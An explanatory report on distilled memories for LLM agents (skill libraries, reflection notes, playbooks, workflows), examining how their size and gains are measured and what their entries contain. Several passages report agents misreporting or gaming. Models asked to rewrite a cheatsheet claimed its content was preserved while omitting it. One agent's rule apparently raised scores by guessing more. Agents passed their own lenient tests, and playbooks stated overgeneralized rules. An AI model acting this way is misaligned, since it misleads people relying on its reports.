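# Small distilled memories in AI agents: how much performance they add and what they contain

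## What is a distilled agent memory, and how are its size and its gain measured?

A distilled agent memory is a short body of text or code that an AI agent, or a person working with it, extracts from past attempts at tasks for the agent to read during later ones. A typical entry is a rule, a fact about a tool, a warning or a few lines of working code. Researchers have built such memories since at least 2023 as a cheap alternative to retraining, and several groups report gains of ten or twenty percentage points in task success. It is harder to say how much text such a gain needs and how much of the gain comes from the text, because the answers depend on what one counts as the memory's size and what one compares the agent with.

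### The agent and the memory cycle

These agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed after release. According to *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model therefore approaches every problem afresh and often repeats mistakes it has already made.

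An agent is such a model inside a loop. Ordinary software sends the model its instructions, the task and the latest observation. The model replies with an action, perhaps a line of code or a click on a web page. The software carries out the action and sends back the result, and so on until the task ends. One complete attempt is an episode. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write a single step as

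$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\theta$ the weights, $I$ the standing instructions, $o_t$ the latest observation and $m_t$ the text the agent has fetched from its memory. Since $\theta$ never changes, anything the agent carries over from earlier tasks must reach the model as text. That text must fit into the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, along with everything else the model reads and writes. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compares the window to human working memory.

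A distilled memory keeps only the information from an agent's past episodes that is judged worth keeping, usually by the model itself. The simplest memory would instead keep the full transcripts, which are long and include failed attempts along with good ones.

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting cycle into three stages: growing, judging and serving. In the growing stage, the agent works through a batch of training tasks, then the model reads the transcripts and any feedback from the environment and writes short lessons. The judging stage determines which lessons to keep, a decision most systems leave to the model that wrote them. In the serving stage, the software places the chosen lessons in the prompt, the text the model receives, on later tasks. One lesson from the paper's experiments was to take identifiers from the output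 of earlier commands and never guess them. The model had tagged it as helpful 166 times and never as harmful.

A growth run is one complete run through the writing phase. Pham and colleagues carried out three for each combination of model, memory system and benchmark, because the same procedure on the same tasks can produce memories of very different value. Du warns that in systems that keep writing while they work, one bad entry can do damage for a long time, because the agent's decisions determine what it records and the record shapes its next decisions.

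### Forms of memory

A skill library holds programs. The best-known early example is that of Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent built on GPT-4 that plays the video game Minecraft. After a program has run and a separate call to GPT-4 has confirmed that the task is complete, the agent stores the program with a description of what it does. For each new task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best.

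Reflection notes are prose that a model writes after a failed attempt. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model reads the transcript of the attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to try instead. The agent keeps only the most recent notes, usually one to three.

With a cheatsheet, the model maintains a single document and rewrites it as it goes. In the basic version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model answers question $x_i$ with memory $M_i$ in its prompt, and a second call to the model produces the next version from the old memory, the question and the answer $\tilde{y}_i$:

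$$M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The correct answer does not appear in this formula. The model has to decide for itself whether its solution was good enough to record.

Each time a model rewrites a whole memory document, it can lose any part of the contents. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a single rewrite that cut a memory from 18,282 tokens to 122. The paper's system, ACE, keeps a list of separate lessons called a playbook. Each lesson has an identifier and counts of how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. One model call draws lessons from a transcript, another turns them into new entries, and ordinary code adds these to the list without changing the existing entries.

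A skill file is closer to a manual for one type of task. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes the common format as a folder containing an instruction file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference material. People write most of these files by hand, so they are a useful comparison for what models write for themselves.

Results for memories that store code should be read differently from results for memories that store advice, because a stored program can do the work when the agent runs it, while a stored rule helps only if the model applies it correctly at the right moment.

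### Stored size and served size

Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. OpenAI puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 words. A memory of 3,000 tokens is about 2,250 words by OpenAI's estimate and 1,800 to 2,400 by Google's. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, so 3,000 tokens fill seven or eight pages. A memory of that size takes up 0.3% of the million-token context window that Anthropic lists for its model Claude Fable 5.2. These conversions are for ordinary English, and the ratios may differ for a memory full of code.

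Memory size can also be measured in lessons. In the groups of ACE lessons for which Pham and colleagues report both lesson and token counts, the average lesson length ranges from about 64 to 128 tokens. At that rate, a 3,000-token memory holds about two to four dozen lessons.

"A memory of 3,000 tokens" can refer to stored size, which is everything the memory holds, or served size, which is the part the model reads on a given call. For an ACE playbook the two are equal, because the whole list goes into every prompt. Voyager's library keeps growing, but the agent still retrieves five programs at a time. The gap is larger still for skill files, because the agent loads a short description of each skill at the start, reads the full instructions only when it needs them, and can run the scripts without loading their text into the context window.

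Served size is the better measure of how much text the model needs for one task. It understates how much the system has stored, because a library that serves 3,000 tokens at a time may serve a different 3,000 for every task.

Served size does not directly give the cost of a task either, because an agent calls its model many times per episode and the memory is in the prompt each time. In the ACE experiments of Pham and colleagues, serving the whole playbook raised average consumption from 59,000 to 212,000 tokens per task. Cost may rise less steeply than token use, because providers cache recently processed text and charge less for it. Zhang and colleagues found that caching cut the cost of input tokens by 82.6% in a test with GPT-5.1.

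### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from six sets of test tasks.

- AppWorld gives the agent everyday jobs in nine simulated apps, such as shopping, music and e-mail, which it operates by writing Python code; *Position* (2026) counts 750 tasks, built from 250 scenarios.
- ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a text-only household in which the agent must, for example, heat an object and put it in a given place, with 3,553 training games and 134 test games set in rooms that the training games never use.
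- WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to find and buy an item that matches a written request.
- TAU2-Bench (also written τ²-Bench, for Tool-Agent-User), by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), puts the agent in customer service with a simulated customer, in 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a demanding high-school competition from which Suzgun and colleagues took 30 questions each for 2024 and 2025.
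- Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that equals 24 and uses four given numbers once each, so that 7, 7, 8 and 11 give 8 × (7 + 7 − 11).

Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly. WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements, so the best agent in the original study scored 62.4 out of 100 even though it fully satisfied only 28.7% of requests. On a set of 30 AIME questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

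### Gain and retained share

Let $V(S)$ be the agent's mean success over a set of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, when it reads memory $S$. Let $V(\varnothing)$ be its mean success with no memory. The gain is the difference:

$$\text{gain}(S) = V(S) - V(\varnothing)$$

The measured gain depends heavily on what the agent without memory still has. Memory systems often come with longer instructions or extra tools, which may help on their own. Suzgun and colleagues therefore ran an empty-memory control, in which the model received the full system's instructions with "(empty cheatsheet)" in place of the memory. Only the difference from that control can be attributed to the memory, and some of that difference could come from having more text in the prompt, regardless of its content. A filler control tests for this by replacing the lessons with irrelevant or generic text of the same length.

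To ask how much of a gain fits into a smaller memory, take $P$ as the full memory and $S$ as the part of it that the agent still reads. The retained share is

$$\text{retained share}(S) = \frac{V(S) - V(\varnothing)}{V(P) - V(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks with no memory and 70% with a playbook of 10,000 tokens. With the playbook cut to 3,000 tokens, it solves 65%. The full gain is 20 points and the remaining gain is 15, so 30% of the text retains 75% of the gain. If the agent had solved 74% with the shorter playbook, the retained share would be 120%. A share above 100% is possible because a cut can remove lessons that did harm.

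The ratio is more sensitive to noise than either score. Pham and colleagues found that evaluating the same playbook a second time could move its score by up to 5 points. If the full playbook in the example had scored 65 instead of 70, the same cut would have retained 100%, and if it had scored 75, the cut would have retained 60%.

The formula for the retained share gives meaningless results when the full memory does not help. In one of the settings that Pham and colleagues tested, an agent using Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 69.9 on AppWorld without a memory, 70.1 with the whole playbook and 71.2 with a version cut to at most 40% of its tokens. Dividing the cut version's gain of 1.3 points by the whole playbook's gain of 0.2 gives a retained share of 650%, but both differences are well within the noise.

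The retained share is even more misleading when the full playbook lowers the score, because its sign is then reversed. In another AppWorld setting, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 with no memory, 31.2 with the full playbook and 81.0 with the cut one. The cut playbook gave the best score, yet its retained share is about −6%. Gemma, with a different playbook, scored 70.6 with no memory, 15.9 with the full playbook and 69.2 with the cut one. Its retained share is +3%, although the cut playbook scored slightly below no memory. The ratio is therefore useful only when the full memory produces a gain clearly larger than the noise, and in other cases the three scores have to be compared directly.

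### What the agent had seen before the test

The same gain can reflect different abilities, depending on whether the agent is tested on tasks it has already tried. Shinn and colleagues let their agent retry the ALFWorld tasks it had failed, with its reflection notes in the prompt, and it solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 consecutive trials. This result measures recovery from failure on a known task, not whether the notes would help with a new one. Wang and colleagues tested Voyager on unfamiliar tasks, after emptying its inventory and placing it in a new Minecraft world.

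What a score measures also depends on when the agent writes its memory. In offline learning, the agent writes its memory on a training set, and researchers then test it on separate tasks. In online learning, the agent updates its memory after each question of the test. The memory may start empty and changes with every question, so an online score is an average over many versions of it. That score depends on the order of the questions and does not give $V(S)$ for any one text. Some experiments combine the two kinds of learning. Zhang and colleagues got their best online result on AppWorld, 59.5, with a playbook already built on the training tasks; the same method reached 56.1 when it started with an empty one.

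Researchers need a further set of tasks to choose between several memories, because if they pick the one that does best on the test, part of its lead will be luck. Pham and colleagues used 90 AppWorld tasks to grow playbooks, another 57 to choose among them and 168 more for the final score.

A gain written with a percent sign can mean percentage points or a relative increase. Offline, ACE raised the average of four AppWorld scores from 42.4 to 59.4, a gain of 17 percentage points, or 40% relative to the starting score. Zhang and colleagues write differences in points with a percent sign, and the "absolute 22%" improvement that Shinn and colleagues report on ALFWorld is also in points. Relative gains look larger for weak agents, since going from 5 to 10 doubles the score and going from 80 to 85 adds about 6%. Gains in percentage points avoid this problem and match the definition of gain above.

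## What do these memories contain?

Some lessons contain information that the model could not have had beforehand, such as the name of a field in a company's database. Others remind the model to use a method that it can already apply but would not have used unprompted. Many entries do some of both. The difference affects how long a memory stays useful, because a stronger model may use the method without a reminder but will still lack the details of a private system.

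Some of the best-documented entries come from two systems that run machine-learning experiments. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Morgan Stanley. A model called the Strategist proposes experiments, and separate calls to the model, called Workers, write and run the code. A campaign can include up to 50 experiments. The Strategist keeps a playbook, which starts out empty and goes into the prompt of every later Strategist and Worker call. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that tests changes to recommendation models, the programs that choose what a user sees. One training run can take days, so a setup mistake can waste a lot of time. Each recommendation model has its own playbook with six kinds of content: key files, conventions for configuration settings, the command for a test run, the recipe for submitting a training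 job, known dead ends, and strategies that have worked.

### Code

GPT-4o's cheatsheet for the Game of 24 is the clearest example of a memory built around a method the model already had. Suzgun and colleagues found that early in a run of 100 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote and saved a Python function that tries the possible arrangements of numbers and operations. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of three operations and five ways of placing brackets, so there are at most 7,680 expressions, which a computer can check quickly. The cheatsheet made GPT-4o run this program on every later puzzle, and accuracy rose from 10% to 99%. The model gained no new ability from the cheatsheet, since it had written the code itself. Under the same procedure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never settled on such a program and kept doing the arithmetic without code, with little improvement.

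Voyager's library consists of JavaScript functions with names like craftStoneShovel() and combatZombieWithSword(). Wang and colleagues show part of a shovel program that is being revised. It counts the sticks in the inventory, checks for planks if there are fewer than two sticks, mines an acacia log if there are too few planks, and then crafts everything in order. GPT-4 very likely knew the recipes from its training data, but it had to find the working sequence of commands by trial.

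Stored code can also contain a fact about the environment that isn't written in words anywhere in the memory. GPT-4 wrote another of Voyager's programs to craft an acacia axe. The program failed with an error because the game has no such item, so GPT-4 rewrote the function to make a wooden axe. Any later program that calls the corrected function avoids the mistake, whether or not the model has a record of the original error.

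### Facts about the environment

The best example of a useful fact in AlphaLab is a short note from a task to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The Workers assumed that the test software passed inputs by position, but it passed them by name, and more than 45% of the first 15 experiments failed. A separate model call, the Supervisor, read the failure logs and added the correct convention to a file that every agent reads. Hogan and colleagues report that the error rate fell below 10% within three experiments. There was no control run, but the note probably caused most of the improvement, because the failures had one cause and the note addressed it. Another Supervisor note, which listed three features that a new version of the PyTorch library had dropped or changed, helped less. Later experiments avoided those errors, but 55% of the campaign's experiments still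 failed for other reasons.

A model cannot know such facts from training, though it can often find them by reading the code or documentation. In Auto-RecSys, even this may be slow because the facts are in thousands of lines of configuration. One entry records that a feature has different names in the running program and the data warehouse. The recipe for submitting a training job has nine fixed parameters, including the hardware type and package version. The agent learned many of these settings from failed jobs.

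Many AlphaLab entries attach a new measurement to a textbook method. One entry includes a reminder that multiplying by a diagonal matrix "is just elementwise multiply", a fact any current model can supply on its own. It also records that the shortcut ran 10 to 68 times faster than the standard routine, which is new information that helps the next Worker judge where effort is worthwhile.

The prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote for ACE on AppWorld include two worked examples of a good lesson. These examples show what the model is meant to write and are not a sample of what it learned. In the first, the agent has to add up payments to roommates and tries to identify these payments by words like "rent" in their descriptions. It gets 79 instead of 1,068. The lesson, 46 words long, begins "Always resolve identities from the correct source app" and names the phone app's contacts as that source.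 In the second, the agent finds only 10 of 23 playlists because its loop stops after a fixed number of pages, and the lesson is to continue until no results come back.

Both points are already in the standing instructions that the agent reads alongside its playbook. Under those instructions, the agent should use the phone app for information about friends and family and loop through all pages. The lessons are more specific, and each describes the mistake to avoid, but they contain little that the agent didn't already have. The lesson quoted earlier from Pham and colleagues, to take identifiers from the output of previous commands, seems similar, since most programmers would call it common sense.

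### Procedures and final checks

A procedure is an ordered list of steps. In Auto-RecSys, the agent reads six key files before changing anything, tests the change in a miniature training run, submits the real job with the nine fixed parameters, then fetches the results and compares them with the baseline. This order is standard practice in machine learning, but the file names, commands and settings are specific to Meta.

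GEPA is a system in which a model reads past attempts and rewrites the agent's instructions. Zhang and colleagues reproduce the full prompt it produced for AppWorld. The prompt's procedure for splitting a bill is to look up the roommates in the phone app, find the bill in a particular folder, divide the total by the number of roommates plus one, and send payment requests through Venmo. An agent could work this out by exploring the apps, but it would need more steps and have more chances to go wrong.

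The prompt has 29 such points in six groups, one for each type of task. Seven name a particular function of an app. Four begin with "Verify" or "Ensure" and are checks on the result, for example that no messages remain after the agent was supposed to delete them. AlphaLab's Supervisor wrote a similar check after a Worker's faulty edit had broken the shared test program: "Always verify harness/runner.py imports cleanly before submitting". Apart from the file name, a competent programmer would already know everything in it. Any value these checks have comes from reminding the model of a familiar habit when it would otherwise skip it.

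Some checks depend on local knowledge. In one AlphaLab campaign, the leaderboard mixed scores from quick trial runs with scores from full 20-minute runs, which could reverse the ranking. An agent that trusted the leaderboard would have drawn wrong conclusions even though the experiments were correct. The Strategist noticed the problem and put a warning in the playbook.

### Dead ends

In AlphaLab's kernel playbook, the Strategist wrote "Do not attempt convolution kernels" because handwritten versions ran at 0.05 to 0.73 times the speed of the existing ones. Convolution is a common operation in neural networks, and the chip maker's own library already does it very fast. A model might have guessed that handwritten versions would be slower, but the failed attempts confirmed it, and after two of them the Strategist cancelled all the convolution experiments still in the queue. Another entry rules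 out a library because its installation on that machine was incomplete. No model could have known that in advance, and it would not apply to a machine where the library is fully installed.

Auto-RecSys relies on dead ends more than any other system here. Li and colleagues examined 31 rounds of experiments on one recommendation model. The agent reads a table of 19 entries phrased as "DO NOT" instructions, each giving an error, its cause and the remedy. For instance, after three jobs failed on one generation of graphics processors, the agent recorded the failures and chose a more stable generation from then on. The paper also reports that the playbook accumulated 49 dead ends and 17 error-and-fix patterns, so the table and playbook counts evidently measure different things.

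The researchers counted the steps per round spent recovering from operational failures, such as a wrong hardware setting. The number fell from 4.0 at the start to 1.3 by round 20, rose when the team switched to a new baseline model, and was 0.5 in the last six rounds. No one ran the same experiments without the playbook, and people may have become better at using the system. Still, whole classes of error disappeared after the agent recorded them, as one would expect if the entries worked.

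Prohibitions also did well in a study of rule files for coding agents. Wang, Cui and colleagues collected 679 such files from GitHub. In their tests, every rule that helped on its own was a prohibition, and every rule that did harm on its own was a positive instruction, such as "follow code style". Their example of a helpful rule, "do not refactor unrelated code", restrains the model from something it tends to do. It contains no facts about any project, so its benefit can't come from new information.

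### General advice

After 20 questions from the 2024 AIME competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cheatsheet held solution strategies for recurring types of problem. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the model's improvement to algebraic and combinatorial insights of this kind. On physics and engineering questions, Claude temporarily stored short "reference guides" to the relevant principles, which the researchers say may have helped. All of this is textbook material that must have appeared many times in the model's training data.

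Advice can become so general that it hardly affects what the model does. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model repeatedly rewrote a prompt for generating software tests, and the versions converged on nearly identical sentences such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Entries can also lose their content entirely. When Suzgun and colleagues asked models to rewrite a long cheatsheet, some wrote that the earlier content was preserved instead of including it.

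### False and outdated rules

The GEPA prompt contains clear overgeneralizations. One point on organizing files gives the example of putting March files in a folder called Rome, April files in Santorini and the rest in Berlin. Another requires every payment request to read "I paid for cable bill." Each almost certainly comes from a single training task, and the second rule is wrong for an agent splitting an electricity bill.

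AlphaLab's playbooks show an agent correcting itself, though not always fully. In one task, it had 20 minutes to train a small language model, which was scored in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 at first recommended 20-layer networks. After these did badly, it replaced the advice with "≥14 layers: Too deep for 20-minute budget". The new rule is also too strong, because a 16-layer network in the same campaign scored 0.782, better than several with 12 layers. Opus also wrote that Muon, a training algorithm, was "Always 5–12% worse" than the standard one, but it based this on only six comparisons, which are too few to support "always". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got its best result on the same task by combining the two algorithms, although that result was worse than Opus's and so does not refute the comparisons.

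After 50 experiments, GPT-5.2's playbook for the task still listed a 24-layer network with a score of 0.979 as the verified best, although an 8-layer network in the same campaign had reached a better score of 0.970.

In their playbooks for the traffic-forecasting task, Opus and GPT-5.2 gave opposite advice about correcting forecasts after the fact. Opus tried 14 such corrections, using more than a quarter of its budget, and concluded that all of them had failed. GPT-5.2 described one such correction as "the single most impactful post-processing step". Both may be right about their own forecasting models, since Opus had settled on one design and GPT-5.2 got its best results with another. But a third agent could not safely adopt either conclusion as a general rule.

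Opus called its design "the clear winner" after about ten experiments, when the design's error was 0.0226 and the runner-up's was 0.0227. It spent nearly all of its remaining experiments on that design and never tried the one GPT-5.2 preferred. It is unclear whether this hurt its final result. In the main results Opus finished slightly ahead, with an error of 0.0214 against GPT-5.2's 0.0220, but an appendix reports an error of 0.0184 for GPT-5.2's design after correction.

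In Auto-RecSys, the agent adds entries on its own judgement, with no other check. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that dead ends are correct by construction, because each one records a failure that happened. The instruction drawn from that failure may still be wrong. When the team changed the baseline model, settings that had worked before became wrong, and five rounds in a row needed repairs. Six ideas that had improved the old baseline also failed on the new one. Environmental facts, the entries most likely to be new to the model, are therefore also the most likely to become outdated.

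A bad entry does the most damage when tasks are similar. Suzgun and colleagues observed that errors tend to cluster among similar questions, and they warn that a faulty rule can spread through them just as a good one can.

### Measured sizes

Few sources report the size of these memories, and they count size in different ways. For memories with a known word count, the table estimates tokens at three-quarters of a word per token, which is probably too low for text full of numbers and code.

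| Memory | Contents | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA prompt for AppWorld, task-specific part | 29 points in 6 groups | 370 words, or 500 tokens |
| AlphaLab, traffic forecasting, GPT-5.2 | priorities, checks, repairs | 800 words, or 1,100 tokens |
| AlphaLab, language-model training, GPT-5.2 | best results, warnings, repairs | 2,000 words, or 2,700 tokens |
| AlphaLab, language-model training, Opus 4.6 | 7 sections | 2,500 words, or 3,300 tokens |
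| ACE playbook for AppWorld | itemized lessons | at most about 13,600 tokens |

The AlphaLab figures are the researchers' own, for playbooks after 50 experiments. The GEPA figure is a word count of the printed prompt, excluding the general instructions before the task-specific part. The ACE figure, about 13,600 tokens, is the difference between the average input per model call with the playbook (24,912 tokens) and without it (11,298). That difference also includes some extra instructions and any change in the length of the agent's transcripts, so it is only a rough upper limit on the playbook's length. At the lesson lengths that Pham and colleagues found, 13,600 tokens would hold 100 to 200 lessons. The rule files that Wang, Cui and colleagues collected contain 25,532 rules, an average of 38 per file.

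AlphaLab's playbooks are thus a few thousand tokens long. The one test of their effect is discouraging. With GPT-5.2 on the language-model task, the full system reached 0.970 bits per byte, and a run without the playbook reached 0.994. Hogan and colleagues present this as a loss of 2.5%. But five runs of the full system from identical starting conditions ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 and averaged 0.994, the same as the single run without a playbook.

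## How much did early skill libraries and reflection notes add?

The early systems added memory together with other new parts, such as a model call that checked the agent's work or permission to retry failed tasks. The best-known results measure the combined effect of these parts. In most runs where researchers removed only the memory, the agent did worse, though sometimes by much less than those results suggest.

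### How Voyager builds its library

Voyager's only standing goal in Minecraft is to discover as many different things as possible. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task. Its prompt describes the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and position, and lists the tasks it has completed or failed, so that the new task is not too hard.
2. The software searches the library. GPT-3.5 drafts general advice for the task, and the software compares this draft and the latest feedback from the game with the descriptions of the stored programs. It does so with embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. The five closest programs go into the prompt.
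3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can call the retrieved programs.
4. The software runs the program and returns the game's messages and any errors to GPT-4, which revises the code. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent asks for a different task.
5. When the judge confirms success, the software adds the program to the library.

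New programs can call older ones, so a few lines of stored code can set off a long series of actions.

### Voyager with and without its library

Wang and colleagues measured speed in prompting iterations, each a round of writing and running code. They ran each version three times, for up to 160 iterations per run, and recorded when the agent first made a tool from each material. They compared it with other agents, including AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them.

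| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Full Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 ± 72 | 7 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 |
| Stone | 94 ± 72 | 9 ± 4 | 11 ± 2 |
| Iron | 135 ± 103 | 29 ± 11 | 21 ± 7 |
| Diamond | never | never | 102, in one run of three |

The library made no clear difference for wood and stone, which the agent reaches before it has stored much. The agent reached iron in eight fewer iterations with the library, but that could easily be chance, given the wide spread and only three runs per version. The diamond result is weaker evidence still, because only one of the six runs succeeded, and that success would have been equally likely with either version if the library had no effect.

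The test on unfamiliar tasks in a new world gives better evidence. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with 50 iterations per attempt. AutoGPT, Reflexion and ReAct (a standard design in which the model writes brief reasoning before each action) failed every time. Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT. In the table, an agent succeeded in all three attempts unless a fraction appears.

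| Task | Full Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 | 36 (2/3) | 39 (1/3) |
| Golden sword | 18 ± 7 | 30 ± 9 | 30 (1/3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 ± 5 | 27 ± 9 | never |
| Compass | 18 ± 2 | 26 ± 3 | 30 (2/3) |

The library cut Voyager's iterations on all four tasks, by between 22% and 47%, though only the compass reduction was much larger than the variation between runs. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. AutoGPT's successes rose from none to four. The library thus mostly saved time for an agent that could already do the tasks, and it made some of them possible for a weaker one.

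Voyager's skill library accounts for little of its most quoted result, a 15.3-fold speedup over AutoGPT in obtaining wooden tools. Voyager needed 6 iterations and AutoGPT needed 92. Without the library, Voyager needed 7, which is still 13 times as fast as AutoGPT. Du nevertheless writes in a survey that Voyager "lost 15.3×" in speed without its library, and that the library "was the performance". A table in the same survey correctly describes the figure as a comparison with earlier Minecraft agents.

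Other parts of Voyager mattered more for exploration than the skill library. The full system found 63 different items in 160 iterations. That number fell by 93% when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order, and by 73% when they removed the judge. The agent found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5. They give no percentage for the library and report only that progress tends to level off in the later stages without it.

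### Notes for a second attempt

Reflexion's notes serve a narrower purpose, since the agent reads them when it retries the task that produced them. In one ALFWorld example, the agent failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp, then wrote a 74-word note (about 100 tokens) recording that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It did so on its next attempt and succeeded. Notes this specific would lose most of their value in a different room. The agent keeps at most three notes, which come to about 300 tokens at this length.

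Shinn and colleagues, however, separated the effect of the notes from that of retries quite well. Their comparison agent on ALFWorld could also start over when it got stuck, but it wrote no notes. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the agent with notes kept solving more tasks through the twelfth, so retries alone cannot account for the 22-point gap.

Another test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Shinn and colleagues gave the model the relevant passages to test only its reasoning. One version read the transcript of its last attempt before trying again, and another also wrote a reflection on it. The version with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. This is evidence that a short diagnosis helps more than the transcript alone. The setting favored the agent, though, because the software compared each answer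 with the correct one and told the agent whether it was right.

For programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests and kept a single reflection. Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections in turn on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems in one attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. It solved 60% with tests alone and 52% with reflections alone. Reflections therefore helped the agent solve four more of the 50 problems, but only when it could also test its code.

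Reflexion scored lower than plain GPT-4 on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises (77.1% against 80.1%), because its feedback came from the agent's own tests, which were too lenient. Of the solutions that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, another Python benchmark, where Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. A small open model, StarChat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without reflections.

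### Rules and examples for new tasks

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of reflection into a memory for tasks the agent had not seen. The agent practises on training tasks, retrying each up to three times in the style of Reflexion. GPT-4 then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes, and maintains a list of general rules. Each new rule starts with a score of two, which GPT-4 can raise by endorsing or editing the rule and lower by disagreeing with it. The software deletes a rule when its score reaches zero.

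During the test, the agent gets one attempt per task. Its prompt contains all the rules and the transcripts of the most similar past successes, two on ALFWorld and up to six on HotpotQA. The agent without memory gets fixed examples instead. Zhao and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested the rules and the transcripts separately.

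| Memory | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 40% |
| Rules only | 36% | 50% |
| Transcripts only | 31% | 55% |
| Both | 39% | 59% |

The rules alone had a retained share of 73% on HotpotQA and 53% on ALFWorld. Transcripts did better than rules on ALFWorld, where the agent has to issue exact commands in the right order and can copy much of a similar episode. On WebShop, rules and transcripts were almost equal, at 37% and 38%.

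One of the HotpotQA rules is to consider that the answer may be in what the agent has already read. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the agent with this rule gave its most probable answer at the end, where the agent without memory might reply "Unknown". Guessing can raise the agent's score because the benchmark gives no points for "Unknown" and deducts none for a wrong answer. Some of the 11-point gain may therefore come from guessing more often.

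Much of the gain also depended on which model wrote the rules. GPT-3.5 carried out the tasks and GPT-4 wrote the rules. When GPT-3.5 did both, HotpotQA accuracy was 32%, a gain of 4 points instead of 11, so the full ExpeL result reflects advice from a stronger model as well as learning from experience. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand after studying the agent's mistakes also reached 32%. Adding the agent's reflections to the material GPT-4 used to write the rules cut accuracy from 39% to 29%, possibly because some reflections were false.

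Two further runs suggest that experience did matter. When GPT-4 drew rules only from the fixed examples, with no practice attempts, the agent did no better on HotpotQA than without a memory. This run resembles a filler control, since the prompt still contained a list of rules from GPT-4. On ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues replaced the most similar transcripts with randomly chosen successes, and the score fell from 59% to 42.5%, close to the 40% the agent scored without memory. Past successes evidently helped because they resembled the task, not simply because they showed good play.

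The smallest memory in the study is a single paragraph. GPT-4 condensed the HotpotQA rules into brief instructions for FEVER, a benchmark in which the agent checks claims against Wikipedia. The score rose from 63% to 70%, or to 65% when GPT-4 wrote the paragraph without seeing any FEVER examples. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the HotpotQA experience, because GPT-4 might have written similar advice from the FEVER examples alone, and the study did not include a run to check this.

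### Recorded routines

A routine is more detailed than a rule but less detailed than a transcript. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores routines called workflows. Each workflow describes a common subtask on a website and lists its steps, with a description of the page, the reasoning and the action for each step. The model replaces details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". New workflows can build on older ones. For example, after learning to find a place on a map by name, the agent added a workflow for looking up a place's postal code.

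The main test used WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent started with an empty memory. After each task, a model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, and if so, the agent extracted workflows from it. The prompt for later tasks on a website included all the workflows for that site.

GPT-4 solved 35.5% of tasks this way. In their abstract, Wang, Mao and colleagues report a 51.1% relative gain over the best earlier agent of the same type, which solved 23.5%. But that agent also read the pages' source code. When they ran it on the same page format as their own agent, it solved 15.0%, making the gain 20.5 percentage points.

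Some of these points come from nearly identical tasks. WebArena generates many of its tasks from templates, so a workflow from one task may solve others that differ only in a name or a date. To exclude these repeats, the researchers tested the agent on 197 tasks, one picked at random from each template group. It scored 33.2%, against 20.5% without workflows. The 12.7-point gain is still substantial, and the agent had fewer tasks to learn from.

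It is less clear whether a model needs to write the workflows. A simple program also built them by removing duplicate action sequences and steps that could not run, without generalizing anything. The agent solved 35.6% of WebArena tasks with these workflows and 35.5% with GPT-4's. It seems to have benefited from having correct action sequences for the site, whether or not a model had summarized them.

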